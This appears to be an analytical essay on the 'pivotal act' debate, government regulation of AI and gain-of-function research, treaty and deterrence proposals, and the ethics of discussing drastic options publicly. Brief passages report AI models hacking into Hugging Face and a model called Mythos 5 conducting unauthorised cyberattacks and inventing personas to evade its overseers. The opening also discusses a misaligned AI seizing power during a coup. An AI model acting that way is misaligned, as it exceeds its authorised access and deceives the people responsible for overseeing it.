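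In a LessWrong discussion of AI-enabled coups, one participant joked that if an AI took over a country on somebody's orders and then handed over the power, alignment seemed to be working. Another argued that a coup attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it. A team that melted the world's GPUs would be in the same position, with a handful of members trying to supervise machines in every country.

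## Whether governments could do the job instead

Governments can already inspect buildings, seize equipment and sign treaties without an AGI. If they stopped dangerous AI in time, no laboratory would have to police the world's computers. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act therefore depends on a political prediction that governments won't stop it. Critch thought they might, provided AI developers showed them what was coming. Governments' actions since 2022, in biology as well as in AI, provide some evidence about both views.

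### The gain-of-function test

The pessimists themselves chose the biological test, which concerns gain-of-function research. This research alters a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to anticipate how pathogens will evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered pathogen could escape.

Critch had argued that an AI company could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation. Wentworth replied that governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of it. He didn't think the analogy was great, but he thought the differences made AI harder to regulate. People know what a plague looks like, he said, while the worst problems in AI are hard to notice, and no giant industry profits from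 making viruses deadlier. Yudkowsky told Critch to "go get gain-of-function banned", which he said should be "vastly simpler" than giving humanity emergency devices that destroy hardware.

The record by 2022 was poor. The US government had stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted the moratorium three years later. It had not restored the moratorium even after a pandemic that many people suspected had started in a laboratory.

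Some readers treated the challenge as a suggestion. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a comment on Critch's post, considers campaigning for a ban as practice, in which campaigners would learn what works or at least run into the obstacles. Failure would also do less harm than a botched attempt to regulate AI, which might turn the industry hostile or give one political party a reputation as the anti-AI party. Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* doubts that a smaller AI disaster would prompt governments to take useful action. In the discussion of that post, a reader asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change Soares's estimate.

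On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order that told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries with weak oversight. Agencies also had to suspend funding for such research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Universities had been preparing for an earlier set of rules that would have taken effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump gave officials 120 days to revise or replace those rules, but they took 441 days.

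The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars agencies from funding work that risks serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it defeat a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their federal grants and their eligibility for new ones for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, called the policy the first explicit prohibition. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, some forty projects suspended by the government in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, will stay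 suspended.

This goes well beyond anything in force when Wentworth and Yudkowsky set their test, but it isn't a ban. A laboratory that takes no federal money may continue the research, and the government only "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American institutions would take a new law. Trump's order called for a legislative proposal on this within 180 days, but the policy, more than a year later, leaves it to a working group. The policy doesn't bind other countries, although the United States encourages them to stop too.

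The rules for federally funded science also leave room for argument. Scientists first judge their own proposals, and a review board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they reported nothing dangerous. The board can also clear borderline projects. Designing a pathogen purely on a computer remains permissible unless the work involves a blacklisted country or institution. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology feared the rules would be too restrictive, objecting in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broadly defined research would leave the country less able to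 respond to outbreaks. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish their guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues in the meantime.

The episode supports the pessimists on speed. The order came five years after the start of a pandemic that killed millions of people, and the detailed policy took more than a year longer. Yudkowsky expected the world to have two years at most between the first AGI and a fatal one. The restriction also may not last, because a later president can withdraw it without congressional approval.

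Wentworth had also asked how demonstrations would lead governments to act, and in this case they don't seem to have had much influence. Scientists had been showing for years that they could make pathogens more dangerous, but by 2025 there had also been a pandemic and a bitter partisan quarrel over who was to blame for it. Trump's order accuses the Biden administration of "recklessness". Governments can come to accept a restriction this way, but nobody could plan on it, and for AI it might require a catastrophe first.

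### Whether the test is a fair one

Several readers thought governments' handling of gain-of-function research was weak evidence about how they would handle AI. One pointed out that an established bureaucracy with decades-old habits oversees that research, whereas AI had no such agency to defend it. Another argued that COVID hurt people badly but mostly left states stronger relative to everyone else, while an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone objected that the pandemic had strained politics and economies in both the United States and China. The point about bureaucracy seems sound to me but incomplete, because by 2026 AI had companies with a great deal of money at stake, and they protect an activity at least as well as a friendly agency does.

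The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* discounts the example for a different reason. It argues that American laboratories escaped restrictions because COVID hadn't come from them, and that the public would demand something close to a shutdown of AI research if journalists could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company. But Trump restricted gain-of-function research while scientists were still arguing about where the virus came from, so governments evidently don't need proof of guilt to act. We can still only guess whether proof would make them act faster.

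The most concrete counterexample was the Biden administration's decision in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to American manufacturers. One commenter thought this should end the debate about whether the US government would treat AI as it had treated risky biology. The restrictions did show that the government would take costly action over AI. But denying chips to a rival helps a country win a race, and the pessimists doubted that governments would hold back their own developers.

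The test was also lopsided. If banning gain-of-function research is much easier than stopping AI, failing to ban it is evidence that AI policy would fail too, but banning it says little about whether AI policy would succeed. A partial, late success therefore makes the pessimistic case somewhat weaker but is little reason for confidence.

### What governments have done about AI

Critch's prediction about demonstrations has fared better in AI than in biology. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were providing alarming demonstrations without anyone arranging them. Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on New York's city council, described two in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), though he admitted to simplifying. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when two of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where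 developers share AI models. Shortly before that, it emerged that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and invented personas to get around its overseers. In August the White House held a summit with leading AI companies.

The federal government had already begun to intervene in June, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Congress has so far produced only proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

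| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Issued | Calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release |
| Commerce Department action, 12 June | Carried out; ended 1 July | Used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Would let a new regulator block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
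| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Would require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Anthropic case is the best evidence that governments can act quickly and can overrule a leading AI company. Officials took two of the world's most capable models out of use with powers they already had. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

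It lasted nineteen days, though, and concerned who could use the models. Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't delete it or stop its maker from training the next one. On Yudkowsky's account, the danger begins once a sufficiently powerful system exists, whether or not anyone has released it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An early look at finished products would miss that danger, though it would catch some others.

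Only the SAFE AI Act would directly affect the pace of development. It had one Republican backer in December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Yudkowsky allowed two years at best and three months at worst, so that delay alone would use up most or all of the time. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law well before anyone built an AGI, which is a good argument for not waiting until the danger is obvious.

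Pressure for such measures has also come from inside the companies. By 30 August, 1,370 employees of leading AI developers had signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They wanted the US government to lead in creating global guardrails to help pace development. The signers know the technology, and many would presumably lose money if development slowed, though they weren't the neutral outsiders Critch had in mind. Their statement is still a request, and the companies were free to go on as before.

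Demonstrations had moved Borelli, a conservative, to support some controls on AI, though well short of a halt. He made the comparison with gain-of-function research himself, and wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents and possibly "speed limits" on development. But he insisted that the government should not "under any circumstance" go as far with AI as it had with viruses. He also thought pacing American developers would be futile unless China did the same, and he urged Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping.

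### Slowing down without a single actor

People who still want a halt need not rely on a laboratory or on a single government with a plan. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, complained of a double standard among people worried about extinction. She had watched them spend years trying to design a machine that could safely take over the world, then dismiss slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She had no firm view on which slowdowns were wise, but she thought the first guess should be that some probably were.

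The actors Grace describes are scientists, funders, chip makers, journal editors, companies and legislators. Most of them need no special authority, because they would be making decisions about their own work, money or products. A researcher can change subject, a company can publish fewer results that help its competitors, and a legislature can restrict computing power by ordinary law. Campaigners can negotiate, pay people to stop, or criticise them in public. Grace suspected that "slowing down AI" made people think of terrorism or an implausible world agreement, and that this had kept them from considering less dramatic methods.

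She supported this with a list of valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethical concerns. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though countries never explicitly agreed on a common policy. She argued that economic incentives are weaker than people assume, and that a useful technology sometimes goes undeveloped for no deep reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

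These cases show that restraint is common. They are weaker evidence that it can hold against an industry that expects enormous profits, or last long enough to matter. Grace anticipated this objection. She thought people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as worthless, when a few years might be very valuable. Yudkowsky had granted that a pact would give people more time, but he and Grace disagreed about what they could do with it.

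Grace reported a harder objection from Scott Alexander, that pressure to slow down works best on people willing to listen, so it may hold back careful American companies and leave reckless or foreign ones in front. Campaigners also need allies. A later reviewer considered the essay among the most important of 2022 and credited it with a large shift in strategy, but was uneasy about the arguments that had since caught on. He thought complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation would count against many useful technologies and had little to do with extinction.

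### The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky now publicly proposes a treaty. He called for an international halt in TIME in 2023, and he and Soares made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a smaller change than it seems, because he had already accepted in 2021 that a complete worldwide halt would work. He didn't expect to get one and still sounds doubtful, but he no longer presents a laboratory's secret act as the goal.

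MIRI researchers drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, far fewer than the largest models of 2025 needed. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. Governments would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build, because better methods would gradually let people do more with the permitted hardware.

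Most of the force in the plan is the ordinary kind that governments use against their own citizens. If a state refused to join and built a forbidden data centre, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept sabotage and, as a last resort, conventional military strikes, even against a country with nuclear weapons. So if everything else fails, the plan still ends in destroying other people's computers. The difference from a pivotal act is that everyone would know the rule beforehand and could avoid the attack by obeying it.

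Rivals might not trust each other enough. Grace's essay explores this problem with a game. A player who builds an AI loses 1 point and has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes 10 points from the other.

- If neither builds, both score 0.
- If one builds alone, it averages −1 and the other averages −10.
- If both build, each averages −6.

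Each player does best by copying the other. A player does better by holding back if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other is building. Imperfect inspections are enough if they keep each side's suspicion below that level. The numbers are invented, and a government that thinks AI is much safer than the game assumes, or victory much more valuable, would build regardless. Inspection can't help in that case, and the obstacle to a treaty becomes the disagreement over how dangerous AI is.

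### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a strategy for a world without that trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if any state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will be frightened enough to stop it. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommend that governments make it stable.

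Under this proposal, each powerful state would act for itself, claiming self-defence rather than relying on a treaty or an international body for authority. It would begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs, and if necessary bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat will be enough, as it has been with nuclear weapons. They also want governments to keep AI chips away from terrorists and to make more chips at home.

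The plan accepts Critch's claim that a bid for control provokes rivals, and tries to use their reaction as a deterrent. A company that planned to melt everyone's GPUs would be an obvious target. But AI research is easier to hide than the missile launches that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent, and a state would have to both detect a project and judge how close it is to success. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since a single state that misread the evidence could strike needlessly.

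### Plan A

*Plan A* (2026) is a scenario of how AI development ought to go, written by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, which is best known for its earlier scenario of how it might go, *AI 2027*. In *Plan A*, several "Mythos moments", alarming incidents like those that made Anthropic's Mythos model notorious, convince the US government that events are spiralling out of control, and it seeks a deal with China to slow AI down. The two governments act under an agreement with each other and with legal power over their own companies. They enforce the agreement by finding and closing data centres that break the rules.

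Readers' objections were mostly about politics. One found it far-fetched to assume that the United States would make only good decisions. Another thought only a right-wing president with some trust from the left could sell such a deal at home, as Nixon had done when he opened relations with China. A third asked who would control the rate of progress from day to day, and what would stop that person from creating artificial scarcity for profit. Someone also worried that a force like America's immigration police would hunt for illegal data centres and arrest people just as carelessly. One reply was that agents can close a data centre and send the staff home, which does much less harm than deporting people.

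One sceptic named the evidence that would change his mind, which few people in this dispute have done. He would support some level of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused a security threat far worse than anything so far. These thresholds are reasonable for someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology, but dangerously late for someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears, since an AI able to replace a fifth of the workforce might already be hard to stop.

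### Does it help that a state is doing it?

One reader's argument against pivotal acts also applies to these plans. The reader argued that stopping people from building AGI is a political problem because it restricts their freedom. Either a majority agrees on a rule and enforces it, or a minority with overwhelming power imposes one. In this view, "pivotal act" is a euphemism for the second option, since an act that the whole world agreed to would just be regulation.

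By that standard the treaty and *Plan A* do much better than a laboratory. Governments can negotiate in the open, so nobody has to recruit staff for a surprise attack. They already have armies and police, so enforcing a limit on chips wouldn't create a new power above every state, the outcome Christiano objected to most. Courts and elections can correct them, at least in some countries. They could also begin now, with systems that are still weak, instead of relying on an AGI that nobody has learned to align.

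The improvement is smaller for people outside the coalition. If Washington and Beijing agree on a limit and threaten everyone who exceeds it, most of the world has no more say than it would in a pact between DeepMind and Singapore. A deterrent strike under *Superintelligence Strategy* is about as unilateral as anything Critch objected to. A treaty made through the United Nations might have wider consent, but it would probably fail if every member had a veto. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* leaves open how many institutions have to agree, because sharing the work among them doesn't settle that.

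Domestic checks can fail too. In the Anthropic case, the Commerce Department relied on its powers over exports, and The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company subject to such action might reasonably ask what rule it had broken. A more serious worry is that elected leaders could carry out the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson described. A halt reduces that danger if it also applies to governments, but increases it if private companies have to stop while a military project continues.

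The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this tension has no easy compromise. Preventing a superintelligence calls for a few authorities to control the technology. They worried more about the misuse of ordinary AI, and thought the best protection against it was to spread knowledge and power widely. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near will therefore see central control as the larger risk. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that his own side's alternatives had a similar problem, since any rule strict enough to stop people from pooling home computers to train an AI also looked authoritarian to him.

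Better evidence on whether governments can do the job would have to come from a case where stopping means giving up something they want. The gain-of-function policy will be more convincing if Congress turns it into law, if it survives a change of president and if China or Europe adopts something similar. In AI, the clearest sign would be a government halting one of its own companies' training runs for months, before release, while a rival country was close behind. An inspection agreement between the United States and China would also be valuable evidence, even if it covered only a few data centres, because it would show whether inspectors can find what the other side wants to hide. If governments still regulate only what companies sell after several more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, Wentworth's doubts will look well founded. That would not make a laboratory's plan any safer, since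 every objection to it would remain.

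## Whether alarming options should be discussed in public

People who agreed that no laboratory should attack its rivals could still disagree about whether anyone should talk about doing so. Someone who considered a pivotal act a crime might want it debated openly so that people could see what was wrong with it, while someone who expected humanity to need one might keep quiet to avoid frightening people who could help. Participants in the 2022 dispute often conflated the two questions. In his long reply to Critch, Bensinger objected at least as much to the stigma he thought Critch was creating as to Critch's opinion of pivotal acts.

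### The case for speaking plainly

Yudkowsky told Critch that he said "burn all GPUs" because he wanted to be frank, and pointed him to George Orwell's 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language". Orwell complained that politicians describe brutal acts in soft, abstract words so that nobody has to picture them. Yudkowsky thought the vagueness of Critch's phrase "AI immune system" had the same effect.

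A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, trying to summarise the argument, suggested that every strategy that would work in the real world may have some part outside the Overton window. If so, Critch's pivotal process has an alarming part too, and people will find it once somebody describes the process in detail. A taboo on alarming options would then cover every option that might succeed.

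Bensinger thought the taboo already existed, and that humanity was endangering itself partly because everyone worried so much about what was acceptable to say. In his view, well-informed people rarely spoke candidly about AGI in public, and they all shaded their views towards treating it as business as usual. Listeners noticed this and learned little from them. He wanted people to talk as though they lived on an Earth that took the problem seriously, and he hoped that this would prove "infectious". He guessed that most people who believed a pivotal act was necessary kept quiet because they expected the discussion to turn ugly.

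Bensinger's guess was about serious public debate, so it may be consistent with Critch's report that he had heard the idea from dozens of people, some of it in conversation at community events. If people recommend pivotal acts at these events but avoid discussing them in print, rivals still hear the alarming part, and nobody gets the chance to correct the reasoning.

Bensinger's best argument was that people should prepare for the possibility that humanity will need a pivotal act, even if they think it unlikely. He imagined a version of Critch who puts the chance at 10%. He argued that this Critch should promote pivotal processes but also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, because making them harder to discuss would slightly improve the odds in the 90% of cases where nobody needs one and would amount to giving up in the other 10%.

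Whether that follows depends on how much the stigma changes in each case. Let *q* be the chance that humanity needs a pivotal act. Suppose stigma lowers the chance of survival by *a* if it does, and raises it by *b* if it doesn't. Stigma helps on balance when

(1 − *q*)*b* > *qa*

If *q* is 10%, stigma is worth having unless the harm *a* is more than nine times the benefit *b*. The threshold rises to 19 times if *q* is 5%, and to 49 times if it is 2%. Bensinger assumed that *b* was small and *a* very large. Critch would have disputed the first assumption, because he thought the racing and fear that such plans provoke were a serious danger. The second assumption is also doubtful, because disapproval on a web forum might not stop a team from planning in private, although the team would then have fewer critics to point out its mistakes.

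People also argued about tone, mostly in the comments under Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". One reader admired most of the post but thought that insulting potential allies was counterproductive. Yudkowsky answered that he had spent years being politer and less personal, and that people would "nod along and go on living their lives." He didn't expect bluntness to work either, but preferred to fail in a new way. Another reader said the bluntness had changed their decisions about their own life. A third argued that AI safety had long had too little influence because its supporters disliked confrontation, and thought Yudkowsky's unusual success was connected to his being more confrontational than most.

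This is weak evidence that shocking people works, since people repelled by the post had little reason to stay and say so. One commenter more usefully separated tone from subject, and thought people can do without a harsh tone much more easily than without whole topics. By that standard, a community could discuss pivotal acts in as much detail as Bensinger wanted and still choose a less frightening example than destroying the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky would probably have answered that a milder example would mislead people about the scale.

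### Kulveit and the opposite orthodoxy

Kulveit wasn't sure that stigma was the problem. He agreed that people in the wider world would be suspicious of many of these proposals if they paid attention. But he thought many people on LessWrong shared what he called orthodox views about sudden change and pivotal acts, and dismissed gentler proposals as unworkable or too optimistic.

Kulveit thought the AI safety community already disapproved of incremental proposals, whereas Bensinger wanted to protect alarming ones from disapproval outside the community. Kulveit thought the term "pivotal act" contributed to the problem. As he understood its definition, it kept people from considering, for example, a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, and from asking which small changes might add up to a large one.

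As a remedy, Kulveit favoured discussing much stranger solutions and futures with the general public, and wanted the forum to discuss more "boring" solutions that the world could roughly agree on. Most groups do the opposite and discuss their wildest ideas only among themselves. His approach would have narrowed the gap between what the community said internally and what it said in public, so outsiders who came across its private discussions would have found them less shocking.

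He gave his 2–5% estimate for a planned pivotal act in reply to Bensinger's 10%. He described it as "one or two bits more extreme", which means halving the odds once or twice. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so halving once gives 1 to 18, or about 5%, and halving twice gives 1 to 36, or just under 3%.

Bensinger said he had never objected to talk of pivotal processes and was glad that Critch had introduced them. He objected to shunning people who thought humanity needed a pivotal act, or who had something good to say about one. He closed by offering to publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, while admitting that he gave them only a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if it is saved. In return, Kulveit and Critch would do the same for pivotal acts. Neither took up the offer in that thread.

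The deal would have settled only how to discuss the subject. Kulveit and Bensinger agreed less than their matching figures suggest, because each gave the low number to the other's approach. Kulveit gave a planned pivotal act at most a 5% chance of being the solution, whereas Bensinger thought a large majority of humanity's hope lay in one, so their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. Kulveit expected the discussion to lead "nowhere in particular". Bensinger was more hopeful, because he thought Kulveit had misunderstood nearly every part of his view and there was still a lot of confusion to clear up.

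### Jokes, villains and trust

Critch wrote *Pivotal Act Intentions* partly to discourage what he called "ambiguous joking" about melting chip factories. He accepted that some people who backed down when he questioned them were only trying to be funny or interesting. But he thought that as AI became more powerful, such jokes could "really freak people out" if they didn't realise the speaker was exaggerating.

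People who make the remark as a joke sound like the dozen or more people Critch met who were serious. An engineer at a rival company who overhears it can't question every speaker to find out who means it. Even if most are exaggerating, the engineer has to worry about the rest.

This complaint is compatible with much of what Bensinger wanted. Someone who writes, "I think the first lab to build AGI should disable the others, and here is why," is being candid and isn't joking ambiguously. Critch treated such people as opponents to argue with, and he described his post as a genuine critique of a position they really held. But he also thought the intention itself did harm, so he can't have wanted a clear statement of it to win many supporters.

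Two commenters went further than Critch. One thought he had underestimated how pessimistic his opponents were, but agreed that advocating pivotal acts could do harm. This commenter wrote that people who urge a lab to act alone when they have little influence over it may get "the worst of both worlds", because the talk does harm and nobody can act on it. The other argued that making AGI safe requires influencing how others develop it, which depends on decision-makers' trust and cooperation. If many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, this commenter argued, decision-makers become less willing to cooperate with any of them.

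The argument from trust holds even if the advocates are right, because people who seem frightening are hard to work with either way. The loss of trust could also affect community members who never advocated anything, since outsiders may not distinguish them from the advocates. The commenter presented this loss of trust as a prediction and gave no example of a decision-maker who had reacted this way.

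Wentworth's remark about villains changed meaning as people repeated it. A reader of Critch's first post had compared pivotal acts to an imaginary campaign against gain-of-function research, in which the campaigners release a harmless virus that makes people favour a ban. "You were supposed to destroy the dark side, not join them!" the reader wrote. Wentworth thought a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses would be a closer comparison. He said he would obviously release it, because official approval would take at least a decade and people would die in the meantime. In making this argument, he advised people to think of themselves as villains. He suspected that most objections to pivotal acts came down to a feeling that only a villain would do such a thing.

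His virus works as described because he told readers to assume it did. Critics of pivotal acts doubted that such acts would work as planned, so squeamishness about playing the villain doesn't fully explain their unease. Another reader suggested replacing "villain" with "antihero", since villains in fiction tend to have intricate plans with a fatal flaw.

Wentworth had offered the word as a private aid to clear thinking. Critch then borrowed it to describe the developers a pivotal act would need. After that, Bensinger complained that people were rushing to establish a norm that treated a large share of possible strategies as villainous and off limits. Anyone who joined the discussion at that point could reasonably have thought the critics had introduced the word.

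One reader also argued that Critch's own post was part of the problem. If outsiders distrust a community because they hear about its pivotal-act plans, the reader said, then a post that publicises those plans in a very negative light will increase the distrust. The reader wanted neutral terms, so that people could have difficult discussions without attracting a backlash. But anyone who publicly discourages alarming talk has to repeat it, and so can't avoid publicising it. Critch could have raised the matter privately, but the people he had in mind were scattered across two communities and he didn't know most of them.

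### What the denial protects against

Yudkowsky admitted in "AGI Ruin" that he also chose the GPU example because it let him tell an indignant reader, "I don't actually advocate doing that". This reason fits poorly with his appeal to frankness.

The reply does protect him against the literal charge that he plans to melt the world's chips, since he can quote it to show that the charge is wrong. It also lets him discuss how powerful the act must be without publishing a plan. Someone with a workable idea for overpowering every AI project on Earth might have good reasons not to post it on the internet. Wei Dai asked him how he intended to share his real idea with the people who ought to hear it, and suggested that he might write about it "in some deniable way" or discuss it privately.

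Readers angered by the GPU-melting example probably object to a small group forcing something enormous on everyone else, rather than to the loss of the chips. Yudkowsky tells them that he has a different act in mind, which is also outside the Overton window. They learn that the real plan may be just as objectionable and that they won't hear the details. The GPU example was at least specific, since the machines would melt GPUs and do nothing else.

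The reason behind the denial doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky told Dai that if "any children get indignant", he could explain that nobody would melt all the GPUs in real life, because doing it safely would take more alignment work than some other act. This will reassure an engineer, but the owner of a data centre will hear that Yudkowsky would leave the data centre alone because destroying it safely is too difficult.

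One LessWrong reader compared burning the GPUs to an act of war and asked, "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?" Someone replied that it had reassured them. They explained that listeners in policy discussions judge a statement by its context as well as its literal content, so they can tell from an openly unrealistic example that the speaker is discussing theory. That is a fair point about the example alone, but listeners who pay attention to context will also notice what Yudkowsky said about his real plan.

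Listeners could still assume too quickly that Yudkowsky's unnamed act was violent, since an idea can lie outside the Overton window without being violent. No mainstream politician would propose uploading researchers, an example from his Arbital page, yet doing so attacks nobody. His unnamed act might have been of that kind, but he gave listeners no way to tell. To a stranger, his careful disclaimer would sound much like the embarrassed retreat of the jokers Critch described.

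The denial also weakens the appeal to Orwell, who criticized writers for keeping the public from picturing what they really propose. Yudkowsky was frank about how much power the act would take and how unacceptable it would sound, but he told his readers nothing about the act itself. He gave them the GPU example as a substitute, chosen partly because he could disown it. By Orwell's standard, the example does only half of what Yudkowsky wanted from it. His next famous proposal met that standard much better because he meant it literally.

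### From the forum to TIME

In January 2022, Alexander (2022) summarized the 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Ngo in *Practically-a-book review*, a blog post that reached people who would never have read the transcripts. Ngo had suggested that "tool AIs", which carry out particular tasks without goals of their own, might be safer, and Yudkowsky had doubted it. In passages reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Eliezer*, Alexander called Yudkowsky "one of the original weird transhumanists" and compared him to Cassandra, the prophet whom nobody believed. He added that Yudkowsky admitted failing at most of his attempts to persuade people. Readers of these passages would have seen Yudkowsky as a pessimist who kept warning others that their plans would fail, and would hardly have thought he had an attack in mind.

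On 29 March 2023 TIME published an essay by Yudkowsky. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky respected the signers but did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth" would die.

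He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. In his view, if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

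He also explained why he was saying this in public. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause extinction, they tended to answer that maybe nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of arguing with people in the field. He wrote that people who reacted this way deserved to know how bad things were and shouldn't be told that six months would fix it. He was making Bensinger's argument for candour to the public instead of to researchers.

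The essay and the GPU example differ in almost every way, but a reader might connect them because both end with somebody destroying other people's chips.

| | GPU example, 2021–22 | TIME essay, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses force | Whoever first has an aligned AGI | An alliance of states |
| Means | Self-replicating molecular machines | Law, treaties and, if necessary, conventional airstrikes |
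| Target | Every GPU in the world | Large clusters that break the moratorium |
| Warning to owners | None described | States announce the rule and the penalty beforehand |
| Yudkowsky's position | Disowned it, but wanted something about as drastic | Advocated it, but didn't expect governments to agree |

The day after publication, a reporter raised the extinction claim at a White House press briefing. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signers of the open letter wanted. He then told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die without an indefinite pause, and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. He went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that a "comprehensive process" was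 in place and mentioned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as its own correspondent Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. Asher (2023) reported the laughter in the headline of an article for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes or GPUs, and the Fox News report also left out the airstrikes. The prediction of extinction was enough to make the room laugh, even without Yudkowsky's more alarming remedies. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming pivotal acts for the ridicule of AI risk in 2023.

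### Violence, bombs and nuclear war

Other readers focused on the airstrike. On 30 March Yudkowsky added a note to his essay responding to people who had quoted his call for law and treaty as a call for "violence". He wrote that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He had stated the drawbacks of his proposal openly so that honest opponents could argue that they outweighed its benefits. He thought his critics were punishing him for following Orwell's advice. He also insisted that the difference between lawful and unlawful force mattered, even though lawful force isn't always right.

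In a second note, dated 31 March, he answered people who believed he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He said he had meant that the allies should be ready to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

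In the second note, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should state in advance what will make them use military force, because a lack of clarity about this is how both world wars started. An alliance that threatens to bomb forbidden data centres wants everyone to know it, since a country that believes the threat can avoid the attack by not building one. This argument for candour doesn't apply to the GPU example, because a laboratory that warned its rivals it planned to disable them would give them time to hide their chips or strike first. Public discussion therefore makes the treaty more effective and the secret act harder to carry out.

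Headlines tended to keep the weapon and lose the treaty.

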